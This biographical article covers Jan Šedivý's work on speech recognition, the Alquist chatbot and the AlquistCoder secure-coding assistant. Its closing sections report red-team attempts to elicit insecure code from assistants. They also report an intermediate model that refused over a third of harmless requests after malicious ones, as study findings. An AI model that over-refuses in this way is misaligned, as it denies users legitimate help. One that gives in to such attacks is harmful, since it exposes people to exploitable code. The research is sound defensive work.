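# Jan Šedivý's career in speech recognition and conversational AI

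## Education and speech recognition research at IBM and Google, to 2010

Jan Šedivý is a Czech engineer who has spent most of his career working on software that recognises speech and, later, software that holds a conversation. He worked at IBM from 1992 to 2008 and at Google from 2008 to 2010. He then returned to the Czech Technical University in Prague (CTU), where his team built Alquist, a chatbot that won Amazon's competition for university teams in 2021.

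He also trained at CTU, where he took his doctorate in 1983 and spent several years as an assistant professor of digital signal processing, the mathematics of measuring and filtering signals such as sound, according to *Professor Jan Sedivy on Winning the Alexa Prize SocialBot Challenge* (2021), an episode of the Voicebot podcast. By the end of that period he was working on speech. In *The one chip speech recognition system*, Sedivy, Filcev and colleagues (1991) described a recogniser that CTU's department of circuit theory was building around a single signal-processing chip, the TMS320E17. They wanted it to be simple and cheap, and hoped to learn enough from it to build something more sophisticated. Much of his later work at IBM also aimed to run speech recognition on hardware that looked too weak for it.

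In 1992 he went to IBM's T. J. Watson Research Center in Yorktown Heights, New York, as a visiting scientist. By his own account, he worked there on signal processing for IBM's first dictation products and led a team that built a speech-driven game for Disney's EPCOT park. He became a permanent member of the research staff in 1994 and moved to IBM in Prague in 2000. Amazon Science's *Alquist (2021)*, a page about the chatbot team, credits him with 19 US patents. Two from the IBM years show his contribution most clearly, but understanding them requires knowing how recognisers worked at the time.

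### How a speech recogniser of the 1990s worked

A speech recogniser is a program that turns recorded speech into text. IBM's recognisers treated this as a problem in probability, an approach that Sedivy (2010), in *Voice*, a set of lecture slides, traced to Fred Jelinek, who spent 21 years at IBM Research. Given a recording Y, the program searches for the sequence of words W with the highest value of

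P(Y | W) × P(W)

The first factor is the probability of this sound if the speaker said W. The second is the probability that anyone would say W in the first place.

The front end, the first stage, cuts the recording into slices of about 10 milliseconds and measures how strong the sound is at different frequencies. It reduces each slice to 39 numbers: 13 for the shape of the sound, 13 for how fast that shape is changing, and 13 for how fast that rate is changing.

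The next step is labelling. The recogniser stores tens of thousands of sound patterns, or prototypes, which engineers computed from recordings of many speakers. A prototype consists of 39 bell curves, one for each number, each with a mean and a variance. The labeller calculates how probable the slice is under a prototype's curves and passes on the best matches, typically the top 100.

The third stage joins slices into words with hidden Markov models. English has around 45 basic sounds, and the recogniser represents each one as a short chain of states, often three, for the beginning, middle and end of the sound. At every slice the speaker either stays in the current state or moves to the next. The states are called hidden because only the sound they produce can be observed, so the program has to find the path through them that best explains the labels. It uses the Viterbi algorithm, which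 keeps only the best path into each state at every slice. Without this pruning, the number of possible paths would become unmanageable within a second of speech.

The language model supplies P(W) by estimating the probability of each word given the words before it. In the 1990s it was usually a trigram model, a large table of three-word counts. To estimate how likely "tea" is after "cup of", engineers count how often "cup of tea" occurs in a body of text and divide by the count of "cup of". "Tee" sounds the same but gets a far lower probability. A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, also predicts the next piece of text, but it uses a neural network trained on very large amounts of text instead of a table of counts.

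In a survey of the field, Rosenfeld (2000) criticised trigram models for ignoring the fact that they were modelling language and treating words as arbitrary symbols. He also reported an informal IBM estimate that these models would stop improving after a few billion words of training text.

### The hierarchical labeller

Labelling required a lot of computing. A program that compared each of the 100 slices in a second of speech with all 20,000 prototypes would make two million comparisons, each involving 39 numbers. Tangora, IBM's early dictation system, ran on an engineering workstation, but the PCs that IBM wanted to sell dictation for were much less powerful.

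*Hierarchical labeler in a speech recognition system* (US patent 6,023,673) describes a way to skip most of the comparisons. Šedivý is one of its four inventors, who also include Bakis and Nahamoo. The patent dates from February 2000, but his slides place the technique in IBM's PC recogniser of 1994.

Suppose there are 100 prototypes, sorted into ten groups of ten similar ones, and each group has an average. The labeller compares a slice with the ten averages, picks the two best groups, and compares the slice with their twenty members. This takes 30 comparisons instead of the 100 needed for a full search. However, the labeller misses the best match if that prototype is in a group whose average scored badly.

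The inventors' example has three levels, with 128 prototypes at the top, 2,048 in the middle and all 20,000 at the bottom. The labeller scores all 128 top-level prototypes, then up to 500 middle-level prototypes linked to the best of those, then up to 500 bottom-level prototypes linked to the best in the middle. This takes at most 1,128 comparisons, about one eighteenth of a full search.

To build the upper levels, the inventors start from a single set of bell curves that averages all the prototypes. They split it into two slightly different copies and assign each prototype to the nearer one by Kullback–Leibler distance, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They then recompute the averages and repeat both steps until the averages settle, which takes 5 to 15 rounds, before splitting again.

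Three further refinements save computation or memory. The labeller can keep only the prototypes whose scores lie within a set margin of the best, instead of applying a fixed limit of 500, which leaves few candidates when the sound is clear and many when it is ambiguous. Neighbouring slices also tend to sound alike, so if two are close enough the labeller reuses the first one's list, which the inventors estimated could save more than half the calculations. Finally, many prototypes share nearly the same curves for some of their 39 numbers, so the inventors grouped the numbers into about 20 bands, mostly pairs, and stored 64 shared curves for each band. Each prototype then needs 20 one-byte references instead of 312 bytes, which reduces the storage for 20,000 prototypes from about 6.2 megabytes to 0.4.

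Bakis and colleagues tested the shortcut's accuracy on a large-vocabulary task with separately spoken words, where a full search had an error rate of 2.7%. With 128 prototypes at the top level and a limit of 500 at the bottom, close to the settings of the worked example, the error rate rose to between 3.16% and 3.53%. The eighteenfold saving in comparisons therefore led to roughly a fifth to a third more errors. With 512 prototypes at the top and limits of 500 in the middle and 1,000 at the bottom, the search needed about 2,000 comparisons, a tenfold saving, and the error rate was 2.71%, almost the same as for the full search. The shared curves gave error rates between 2.90% and 3.53%, depending on the settings.

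According to Šedivý's slides, IBM gave him an Outstanding Innovation Award in 1996 for the algorithm that let labelling run on a PC in the dictation product VoiceType 3.0, and its successor, ViaVoice, also used the algorithm. The patent names four inventors but does not specify what each contributed. The slides also list other components that made the PC version possible, including a heavily compressed language model and an add-on board for the front end, which was later replaced by integer arithmetic on the PC's processor.

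### A language model for Czech

The second invention deals with P(W) for inflected languages such as Czech, in which one word takes many forms by changing its ending. *Statistical language model for inflected languages* (US 5,835,888), a November 1998 patent that Šedivý shares with his IBM colleagues Kanevsky and Roukos, states that a Czech noun has fourteen mostly distinct forms, a common type of adjective about 60, and a verb some 300. A vocabulary of 40,000 dictionary entries therefore yields about 2.5 million word forms. Trigram models worked well for vocabularies of up to 64,000 words with a few hundred million words of training text. For 2.5 million forms, the table of three-word combinations would be far too large to search in real time, and most of the combinations would never appear in the training text.

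The inventors' answer was to cut words into stems and endings and count those. Their worked examples are mostly Russian, but the Czech word *žena* ("woman") will serve as an illustration, here with the adjective *krásná* ("beautiful"):

| Role in the sentence | Phrase | After splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | krásná žena | krásn + á, žen + a |
| Direct object | krásnou ženu | krásn + ou, žen + u |
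| "To" or "for" her | krásné ženě | krásn + é, žen + ě |
| "Of" several women | krásných žen | krásn + ých, žen + (empty) |

*Žena* has ten different spellings across its fourteen forms. A thousand nouns with exactly the same pattern would need ten thousand entries in a list of whole words, but only a thousand stems and ten endings once they are split. The ending in the last row is empty because some stems are complete words by themselves.

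The inventors build several models from the split text. One counts sequences of stems, which carry the meaning, and another counts sequences of endings, which carry the grammar. The endings model captures patterns that a whole-word table misses. From *nová škola* ("new school") and thousands of similar pairs, it learns that a noun in *-a* often follows an adjective in *-á*, so it can score *krásná žena* above *krásná ženu* even if neither phrase occurs in the training text. The inventors also count stems and endings together in their natural order, and for each stem they store the probability of every ending it can take. Impossible endings get a probability of zero, so the recogniser skips them. The final score is a weighted sum of these models. Engineers choose the weights by running the recogniser on sample recordings and keeping the combination with the fewest errors.

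If every word is split into two pieces, a window of three pieces covers only a word and a half of context, which is presumably one reason for keeping a separate model of stems. Šedivý and his colleagues returned to this problem more than once. Kanevsky, Monkowski and Sedivy (2000), in *Apparatus and method for forming a filtered inflected language model*, sorted word forms by how often they occur. In a later patent, Gopalakrishnan, Kanevsky and colleagues, including Šedivý, left common word forms whole and split only the rare ones; their stated goal was real-time recognition. That looks like a sensible compromise, since common forms occur often enough to be counted whole.

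### Embedded ViaVoice and the Prague laboratory

Once dictation ran on a PC, IBM worked on running speech recognition on smaller devices. By his own account, Šedivý managed the speech recognition in a "network car" that IBM exhibited at the COMDEX trade fair in 1997, and he became the principal designer of Embedded ViaVoice, IBM's recogniser for cars and handheld devices. In his slides, he dates the move to such devices to 1999.

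Much of this work took place at IBM's speech laboratory in Prague, which Šedivý says he founded and which he led from 2000 until January 2008. The founding date is not quite clear. *Speech in 2008*, an announcement for a talk by the laboratory's next manager, Jan Kleindienst, gives it as 1995, when Šedivý was still on the staff in New York. Kleindienst joined the Prague group in 1997, so some form of it existed before Šedivý moved back. Šedivý may have set it up from Yorktown Heights.

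The hardware was severely limited. *Embedded ViaVoice* (Beran, 2004), a paper with Šedivý among its seven authors, gives the minimum requirements as a processor running 40 million instructions a second and about one megabyte of working memory. The chips had no floating-point unit, the circuit that handles decimal fractions quickly, so the programmers wrote the engine in whole-number arithmetic. They also gave up free dictation. The software followed a grammar, a fixed map of which words may follow which, and was meant for commands such as dialling a number or changing the radio station.

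The fullest account of the design describes a slightly earlier research system of the same kind. *Low-Resource Speech Recognition of 500-Word Vocabularies* (Deligne, Eide and colleagues, 2001), which lists Šedivý among its eight authors, aimed to recognise 500 words on a processor running about 50 million instructions a second. The front end took a slice of audio every 15 milliseconds, which alone meant a third less work than taking one every 10 milliseconds. It also detected silence and discarded it before the labelling and search stages.

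The acoustic model, the recogniser's store of sound patterns, held just over 10,000 sets of bell curves. Complicated sounds such as vowels need more of these than sounds such as "s" or "f", so the team gave each sound the number that scored best on the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards fit to the training recordings and penalises every extra parameter. The total number of sets hardly changed, but the word error rate fell from 4.80% to 3.72%.

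The researchers also merged stretches of sound shared by many paths through a grammar, which cut one command grammar from 18,685 states to 4,657 with no effect on accuracy. This saved memory as intended, but the speed gain was disappointingly modest. Merged paths must branch apart again, and every branch interrupts the processor's pipeline, which lets a chip start on the next instruction before finishing the last.

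Deligne and colleagues then tested their baseline model in a car. In the table, the first figure in each pair is the percentage of words the system got wrong, and the second is the percentage of utterances with at least one mistake.

| Task | Standing still | 30 mph (50 km/h) | 60 mph (100 km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses | 2.7 / 10.0 | 4.0 / 13.7 | 7.9 / 25.7 |
| Commands | 1.0 / 2.8 | 1.7 / 4.3 | 6.0 / 12.9 |
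| Digits | 1.2 / 7.9 | 3.2 / 18.8 | 15.5 / 55.3 |
| Radio control | 0.9 / 3.2 | 1.5 / 6.1 | 5.4 / 18.9 |

The system did well in a parked car, but at motorway speed it got more than half of all digit strings wrong, and a single wrong digit makes a phone number useless. The team gave the digits their own sound models, trained specifically to tell one digit from another. This reduced the share of strings the system got wrong at 60 mph from 55.3% to 51.2%, still far too high for dialing. It also made address recognition slightly worse in a stationary car.

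Users could add words of their own, such as a friend's name, by saying them once or twice. Twenty speakers each recorded 35 new words in a quiet room and then used them in the car. After the team cleaned up the pronunciations the system had derived, its better model missed 7.6% of the new words at a standstill and 10.1% at 60 mph.

Later work loosened the 500-word limit. Novák, Hampl and colleagues, again including Šedivý, designed a search for lists of thousands or tens of thousands of words, such as street names or songs (*Two-pass search strategy for large list recognition on embedded speech recognition platforms*, 2003). An IBM product sheet still lists an active vocabulary of 500 words for every edition, though the two more expensive editions could swap in new words without limit. In January 2006, Peterson reported in *IBM Strives for Superhuman Speech Tech* that version 4.4 would let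 drivers phrase commands more freely instead of memorising set phrases.

Kleindienst said the product sold more than 7 million licences worldwide for in-car use, with Honda, Toyota and GM as customers. Šedivý says only that it sold "millions" on the US market, and he lists IBM awards for the embedded engine in 2000 and 2004. Both men ran the laboratory, so neither figure is independent. IBM did not stay in the business for long after Šedivý left. According to his slides, the speech company Nuance acquired the rights to IBM's speech patents in 2009.

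### Google, 2008 to 2010

As a technical lead manager at Google, Šedivý managed the adaptation of Google Maps for the Czech market and others in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. This involved importing new map data, matching addresses to points on the map and adding public transport information. He also ran the region's internationalisation team, which handled details such as phone number formats.

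He managed Google's support for inflected languages, returning to the problem his 1998 patent had addressed. A search engine that treats *žena* and *ženami* as unrelated words will miss pages, just as a speech recogniser misses phrases. He also managed spell checking and a feature for automatically restoring accents, which Czech users often leave out when they type.

He returned to CTU in May 2010. That October he gave a talk at the European Computer Science Summit and demonstrated voice search and text message dictation, with a Czech version, on a Nexus One phone. He argued that the best accuracy now came from training on all the available data using huge clusters of computers, in contrast to the one-megabyte engines he had built at IBM. His list of unsolved problems included noise, accents and "semantic extraction", which is working out what the speaker means.

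## The return to Czech Technical University and the Alquist chatbot, 2010 to 2023

According to his CV, Šedivý returned to CTU in 2010 to teach newer subjects such as cloud computing and the analysis of very large data sets, to do research with students, and to help new technology firms get started.

Soon after returning to the university, Šedivý founded eClub, a platform for student start-ups, and invited successful entrepreneurs to speak. In *Five years at CVUT*, a post on his blog, Šedivý (2015) admitted that the talks drew crowds but produced few companies. Doctoral students preferred research, master's students were busy with coursework, and the most conscientious students were the least tempted to start a firm. In 2014 he added a summer camp where about 25 students worked on industrial projects. For the 2015 camp, partners such as the search company Seznam.cz and the antivirus maker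 Avast provided mentors and helped fund scholarships of up to 10,000 crowns a month. They also supplied real data, which Šedivý considered essential for research on machine learning.

He came to use the camp to recruit for his research group, then called the Cloud Computing Center. At CIIRC he heads the Big Data and Cloud Computing group, which appears to be its successor. CIIRC lists conversational AI and large language models among the group's topics. The group also builds voice assistants with companies in fields such as the car industry and healthcare, and still supports eClub.

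His CV lists him at CIIRC from May 2010, which cannot be right because CTU founded the institute only in 2013, according to RICAIP's *Czech Institute of Informatics, Robotics, and Cybernetics, CTU in Prague*. In June 2015 Šedivý still described his group as part of the Faculty of Electrical Engineering. By late 2017 he was at CIIRC, according to *Studenti ČVUT si z finále The Alexa Prize v Las Vegas*, a report in the Czech technical weekly Technický týdeník. He therefore moved between those dates, and the CV seems to have merged his two CTU posts into one.

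The summer camp's best-known product was YodaQA, a program that answers factual questions. Petr Baudiš developed it, as Šedivý (2015) noted in *YodaQA*. The program matched names in a question to Wikipedia entries and searched databases and ordinary text for the answer. In the summer of 2016, several eClub students worked on YodaQA and experimented with simple voice control for the home. That September, Amazon announced a competition that suited them well.

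### The Alexa Prize

In Amazon's Alexa Prize, university teams competed to build socialbots, chatbots for open conversation on everyday topics. More than 100 teams applied for the first round. Amazon gave the selected teams grants and free computing, but the main attraction was access to its customers, because few university groups could otherwise have tested a chatbot on the public at this scale.

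In the first round, according to Amazon's account, *Conversational AI* (Ram, Gabriel and colleagues, 2018), a customer who said "Alexa, let's chat" reached one of the socialbots at random, without learning which university had built it, and could stop at any time. Alexa then asked, "How do you feel about speaking with this socialbot again?" and took a rating from one to five stars. Amazon had planned to accept only whole numbers, but so many people gave answers like "three and a half" that it began accepting fractions.

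Amazon also handled the speech recognition and the synthetic voice. The teams received text and sent text back, so Šedivý's students did not have to build the part of the system he had specialised in at IBM.

In the first two rounds, customer ratings decided two of the three finalists and Amazon picked the third. The finals took place behind closed doors. *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Khatri, Pan and colleagues, 2018) describes how, in 2018, one person talked to the socialbot while three judges listened. The conversation ended when two judges signalled for it to stop, and each judge then rated it from one to five stars.

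The larger goal was to hold a coherent and engaging conversation for 20 minutes, which would earn the university $1 million. Later rounds required an average score of at least 4.0, and at least two-thirds of the conversations in the final had to last 20 minutes. Šedivý compared the task to walking into a bar and talking to a stranger for 20 minutes.

### One remark through the first Alquist

The students named their socialbot after the human builder in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* who outlives everyone else. They first tried to build it entirely from neural networks trained on film scripts and Reddit discussions. Šedivý (2017) wrote in *Alquist made it to the Alexa finals* that the replies were mostly "very generic and boring". The team lacked good training data, so it went back to older methods and a set of rules, and kept neural networks for particular tasks.

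Pichl, Matulík and colleagues (2018), in *Alquist*, describe the result. Suppose a user opens a conversation with "I really liked Frozen".

Alquist first restores the capital letters that speech recognition loses, because its name finder was trained on normally capitalised sentences and might miss "frozen" in lower case. It labels each word's part of speech and works out the grammar. Then it looks up "Frozen" in Microsoft's Concept Graph, a database of what words can refer to, which lists "film" and "processed food" among other meanings. A tool adapted from YodaQA finds the matching Wikipedia entry.

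Next, Alquist checks the speech recognition. Amazon supplies up to five guesses at the sentence, with a probability for each word. Alquist averages these probabilities for each guess and keeps a guess if its average is above 0.7. If no guess passes, it asks the user to repeat the sentence. It also compares the text with a list of banned words and declines the topic if it finds one.

The remark now reaches the dialogue manager, the part of a chatbot that decides what it says next. Alquist's has two levels. The top level chooses between small talk, factual questions, questions about Alquist itself, requests for its opinion, and prepared dialogues on ten main topics, including films, sport and news. A neural network makes this choice based on the remark, its key phrase and the previous state of the conversation. If it chooses a prepared dialogue, Alquist can use the name in the remark to select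 the topic. For each topic, it adds up how common the related meanings of "Frozen" are, then picks the topic with the highest total. There was no dialogue about food, so Alquist would presumably choose films.

The film dialogue has its own manager, which follows a hand-written map. Each point on the map is an action, such as giving a reply, saving a fact about the user or fetching film data from an online database. The user's words or the data determine which action comes next. For each reply, Alquist picks at random from several templates and inserts the name of the film, so that users do not all hear the same sentence. Amazon's software then reads the reply aloud.

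When the user answers, Alquist stays in the film dialogue unless it detects a new topic. It also skips checking whether it recognized the words correctly, because a prepared dialogue can often continue even if some words are unclear. If the answer fits none of the dialogue's prepared paths, a second neural network generates a reply.

This network, which also handled small talk, was of a type first used for machine translation. One half turns the user's sentence into a list of numbers, and the other half turns those numbers into a new sentence. The students trained it on 3 million pairs of messages and replies from Reddit. They accepted that conversations were worse when the network took over.

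The team had practical reasons for this mixture. Prepared dialogues could include facts about a particular film or sports team, which the network could not reliably supply. Students could also write a dialogue on a new topic without any training data, then use the resulting conversations to train a network later. Even at the top level, the team's neural network did only slightly better than logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method, identifying what the user wanted in 92.7% of test cases compared with 92.6%.

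Pichl and colleagues published average ratings for each part of Alquist. Fun facts scored 3.97 and jokes 3.93, compared with 3.62 for small talk. Films, the first topic the team wrote, scored 3.67. These differences are hard to interpret because users rated whole conversations, and the team assigned each rating to every dialogue in the conversation. A user who stayed long enough to hear a joke may already have been enjoying the conversation. Dialogue lengths are better evidence because the team timed each dialogue separately. Users spent an average of 102 seconds on news, 69 on films and 40 on small talk. The students' explanation was that prepared dialogues gave users something else to discuss, whereas the network used for small talk gave a single closed reply that left them unsure what to say.

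### From rules to generated text

By the end of the first round, Alquist had hundreds of rules. Šedivý (2018) wrote in *We are the Alexa Prize finalists again* that they worked for cooperative users, but that anyone who said something unexpected caused trouble. The rules were also laborious to write and difficult to change. For 2018, the team discarded the code and started again.

In the new version, LSTMs, neural networks that remember earlier parts of a sequence as they process it, took over most of the dialogue management. Each smaller dialogue had its own network. A student drew the dialogue as a branching tree in a graphical editor, and a program turned the tree into a large set of example sentences for training. To speed up training, the team replaced names with placeholders, so "I liked Frozen" and "I liked Titanic" would become the same example. Another network sorted each remark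 into one of about 30 types. New dialogues now took much less work to create, so the team could cover 26 topics.

People still wrote much of what Alquist said. The LSTMs mainly changed how it chose the next line, which made it better able to handle unexpected answers. Other teams also relied on written material. Khatri and colleagues reported that when Heriot-Watt University removed components from its socialbot one at a time, removing a rule-based component affected ratings the most. They also noted that such components coped badly with the variety of things people say in a long conversation and bored returning users.

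By 2023 much better text generators were available. *Alquist 5.0* (Kobza, Čuhel and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team combined the dialogue trees with Barista, a neural network that generates replies. Generated text had been a last resort in 2017, and the team now made it a central part of the design. Šedivý told the weekly Technický týdeník that summer that Alquist was a hybrid of language models and scripts. That round also introduced pictures and text for Alexa devices with screens.

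### Results and what the ratings measure

The table gives Alquist's results in the five rounds. The figures come from the University of Washington's *UW students win Amazon's inaugural Alexa Prize* (2017), Amazon's *2018 Alexa Prize winner is the University of California, Davis* (2018), Emory NLP's *Alexa Prize Winner 2020* (2020) and two Amazon Science announcements. These sources do not cover every cell.

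| Final | Place | Prize | Alquist's average score | Average conversation | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Second | $100,000 | 2.72 | 3 min 55 s | University of Washington (3.17; 10 min 22 s) |
| 2018 | Second | $100,000 | – | – | University of California, Davis (3.1; 9 min 59 s) |
| 2020 | Third | – | 3.14 | – | Emory University (3.81) |
| 2021 | First | $500,000 | 3.28 | 14 min 14 s | Alquist |
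| 2023 | Third | $25,000 | – | – | University of California, Santa Barbara |

Amazon awarded two sets of prizes in 2023. Alquist came third for overall performance, behind Santa Barbara and the Stevens Institute of Technology. Stanford came first for scientific innovation, where Alquist was not in the top three.

Alquist improved greatly in the length of its conversations between 2017 and 2021, but its scores were less impressive. Its winning score in 2021 was only 0.14 higher than its third-place score in 2020, and about half a point below Emory's 2020 score. Either the 2021 finalists were weaker than Emory's socialbot or the judges were stricter, but it is unclear from the scores alone which. No team won the $1 million in any of the five rounds.

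Customers gave the socialbots higher ratings than judges did. In the 2017 semifinals, customers rated Alquist among the top two. By the end of that round they gave the three finalists an average of 3.45, while the judges' scores in the final averaged 2.75. Ram and colleagues found a similar gap earlier in the semifinals, when Amazon employees acted as judges. The employees rated the socialbots 20% lower than the public did but ranked them in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.93. The ratings were therefore a good guide to which socialbot people preferred but a poor measure of how well it could converse in absolute terms.

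Customers rated how willing they were to talk to the socialbot again, which depends on entertainment as well as understanding. Some teams exploited this in 2017 by adding games and quizzes, which raised both ratings and conversation lengths. Amazon made the teams remove them, and banned games and quizzes the following year. Customers' expectations may also have risen as socialbots improved, which would make the ratings understate progress. To allow for this, Amazon sent some of its 2018 customers to the 2017 winner, with updated information. All three 2018 finalists, including Alquist, were rated higher than the 2017 winner. Since Alquist had finished well behind that socialbot in 2017, this is the clearest evidence that the rewrite worked.

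### The students and their adviser

Students built Alquist with Šedivý as their faculty adviser. According to Šedivý's *We are second again* (2018), Jan Pichl, a doctoral student, led the team in 2017 and 2018. Jakub Konrád led the winning team of 2021, whose other members were Petr Marek, Petr Lorenc, Van Duy Ta and Ondřej Kobza, according to Czech Technical University (2021). Kobza was then writing a master's thesis on text generation, and two years later he was first author of the Alquist 5.0 paper. His teammates in 2023 were Marek, Jan Čuhel, David Herel and Tommaso Gargiani. Marek took part in all five rounds.

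Some of the main design ideas also came from students. The dialogue manager that replaced most of the rules came from the master's thesis of a student whom Šedivý calls only Petr in a summary of a talk. This was almost certainly Marek, who specialised in dialogue management. The same summary credits Ondřej, probably Ondřej Hrách from the 2017 team, with inventing and writing the dialogues.

Šedivý is the last-named author of the paper on the first Alquist, which does not specify each author's contribution. His clearest contributions to the project were founding eClub, where the first team met, and running the research group in which several members took their doctorates. His years in industry may also have helped. In 2017 he wrote that the team had to treat Alquist "more as a product than an interesting university experiment", because real customers were using it every day. The students had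 to test each new version thoroughly before releasing it, and they wrote software that searched the stored conversations for misunderstandings and estimated how happy users were with each part.

The team also had to write natural spoken English as non-native speakers, and Šedivý wrote that polishing it took a lot of effort. In 2018, for the second year running, the team was the only finalist from a country where English is not the main language, according to Radio Prague's *Czech students create award-winning chatbot*. Pichl told the station that the first Alquist had often repeated itself and that users enjoyed the rewritten version more.

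## Companies, secure code and office tools built on language models, since 2019

### PromethistAI and Flowstorm

While Alquist was still competing for the Alexa Prize, some of its builders started a business based on their tools. Šedivý co-founded the Prague company PromethistAI in November 2019, according to *Jan Sedivy*, a profile in The Org's directory of company staff. A second profile there, *Jan Šedivý*, lists him as chief research and development officer. The company started with Flowstorm, a web platform for building chatbots and voice assistants, according to Serchen's *What is Flowstorm?*, a listing that repeats the company's own description.

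*Flowstorm* (Pichl, Marek and colleagues, 2022) explains how the platform works. Five of the seven authors, including Šedivý, belonged to both CTU and the company, and they used Flowstorm to build the version of Alquist that won in 2021. A designer draws a conversation as a graph of connected boxes, much as the students did for the 2018 Alquist. Each graph covers a small subject, such as the user's favourite film, and designers can reuse it in other applications.

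If the bot asks about films and the user answers, "My favourite movie is Matrix", Flowstorm first replaces the title with the label "movie", the same kind of placeholder the team used in 2018. It then turns the sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compares this list with example answers the designer has written. Some examples apply only at this point in the conversation, while others, such as a request to stop, could apply anywhere. Flowstorm picks whichever set contains the closer match, and a small classifier trained on that set chooses the next box.

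If no example is close enough to the user's remark, Flowstorm can pass the conversation to a text generator, as the first Alquist did. Flowstorm's generator is based on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. It comments on the remark and asks a question, comments on the user's reply, and then returns the conversation to the graph. Pichl and colleagues compared Flowstorm's features with those of rival tools but did not measure the quality of its conversations, so Alquist's victory is the best evidence that the platform worked.

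In slides from a 2023 talk, Šedivý showed several applications. A repair guide for T-Mobile, hosted on a Flowstorm address, led customers through a fault by having them press buttons, mostly "yes" and "no". A bot for the Czech Industrial Property Office worked from prepared answers to questions such as how to register an industrial design abroad. For each answer, someone wrote several versions of the question, and the bot looked for the version closest to what the user had typed. This method was fast and needed no training, but it suited only tens or hundreds of questions, and the bot had difficulty recognising a question that nobody had prepared for. Šedivý also showed Elysai, a well-being app in which people talk to digital characters.

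It is unclear which of these were paying customers of PromethistAI and which were university projects. The two overlap, and CIIRC lists Promethist beside Alquist among his research group's projects. According to the directory RankmyAI, by August 2025 the company was offering "digital humans", animated customer service characters that clients could build without programming. The directory put its staff at 11 to 50. That description may be out of date.

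### Amazon's contest in secure coding

In 2025 a CTU team entered the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, which followed the Alexa Prize, with an assistant that writes Python code. LLMs often write working code that an attacker could exploit. For example, Python's eval() function runs any text it receives as code. If a website passes a visitor's input to eval(), the visitor can run commands on the site's server. Someone who asks for help with this function probably means no harm, so a good assistant would suggest a safer function that accepts only plain values, such as numbers and lists, instead of refusing.

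Sahai, Goyal and colleagues (2025) describe the competition's rules in *Amazon Nova AI Challenge*. Amazon chose ten university teams, and each received a $250,000 grant, according to AIC FEE CTU's *Team AlquistCoder advances to the finals of Amazon Nova AI Challenge*. Five teams built safe coding assistants from the same Amazon model, which had 8 billion parameters, the numbers a neural network adjusts during training. The other five built automated testers to find the assistants' weaknesses. In Purdue University's *Purdue CS team earns recognition in Amazon Nova AI Challenge*, a team member compared this work to crash-testing cars.

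In each tournament, every assistant faced 1,000 conversations of up to five exchanges. It lost a conversation if it wrote insecure code or helped with a cyberattack. CodeGuru, an Amazon program that scans code for known weaknesses, checked the code, and three security experts decided by majority vote whether the assistant had helped with an attack. An assistant could have won every conversation by refusing to answer, so Amazon also tested how useful it was and cut its score sharply if it had become less useful than the original model.

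Ondřej Kobza, who had worked on Alquist, led the team. Šedivý and the security researcher Sebastian Garcia were its academic advisers, according to Czech Technical University (2025). The team's assistant, AlquistCoder, entered the final in first place and finished second among the defenders, behind the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. AIC FEE CTU's *CTU's team AlquistCoder places second in Amazon Nova AI Challenge finals* gives the prize as $100,000. Šedivý later described the result as second out of more than 90 competitors. That number presumably counts every university that applied, because only five teams built assistants.

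### How the team trained AlquistCoder

*AlquistCoder*, a paper by Kobza, Černý and colleagues with Šedivý as fourth author, describes a system of three models. The first sorts each request as harmless, malicious or sensitive. The second, the coding model, then receives instructions to answer harmless requests in full, refuse malicious ones politely, or answer sensitive ones briefly without detailed explanations. The third checks any code for weaknesses. If it finds one, the coding model tries again, up to twice. To save time, the system does not check the final attempt.

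The team trained the coding model in two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate about 700,000 examples of requests and good answers. Other LLMs wrote roughly 500,000 of these examples. For variety, an LLM wrote requests that combined items from the team's lists of topics, algorithms and known types of weakness. Another LLM corrected faulty requests, filters removed near-duplicates, and team members read 200 random samples from each set. LLMs then wrote the answers, and CodeGuru scanned any code in them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, repaired the code CodeGuru flagged, and the team discarded any that still failed. For harmful requests, the example answer was a refusal.

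Because imitation does not teach a model what to avoid, the second stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), gave the model two answers to each request, one preferred and one rejected, and trained it to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. In many of the secure-coding pairs, the rejected answer was insecure code that AlquistCoder had generated, and the preferred answer was a safe version from Claude. For harmful requests, the model learned to prefer a refusal with a reason over an attempt to help. DPO also scores whole answers, while fine-tuning scores them one small piece of text at a time. Scoring whole answers suits secure coding because a weakness may become visible only when the program is complete.

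The table compares Amazon's original model with AlquistCoder at three stages. The AlquistCoder figures are for the whole system, including the two checking models.

| Test | Amazon's model | After fine-tuning | First DPO version | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code written | 42.8% | 73.6% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| Successful attempts to elicit insecure code | 38.8% | 17% | 10% | 9.2% |
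| Programming problems solved | 51.2% | 57.2% | 56.9% | 55.3% |
| Other coding requests answered well | 92.4% | 88.4% | 95.5% | 94.8% |
| Security concepts explained well | 94.0% | 87.2% | 93.8% | 95.0% |
| Harmless requests refused after malicious ones | 0.0% | 26.0% | 36.5% | 1.7% |

The last row shows how hard it was to make the assistant safe while keeping it useful. The first DPO version wrote secure code 90% of the time, but it refused more than a third of harmless requests that came after a malicious one in the same conversation. The team wrote preference pairs to correct this, and the final version almost never refused such requests.

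The team used its own secure-coding test, and used CodeGuru both to mark it and to filter the training data, so the model may have learned partly to pass CodeGuru's checks. Results on CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark with its own checking tool, are more reassuring because the team kept the benchmark's secure-coding tests out of the training data. There, 94.0% of AlquistCoder's code passed when the model followed an instruction and 89.5% when it completed existing code. GPT-4 scored 62.7% and 49.9%, but it was a general assistant from 2023 and a weak comparison by 2025. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) reports that none of the newer LLMs it tested wrote fully secure code in all ten scenarios, in any of four programming languages.

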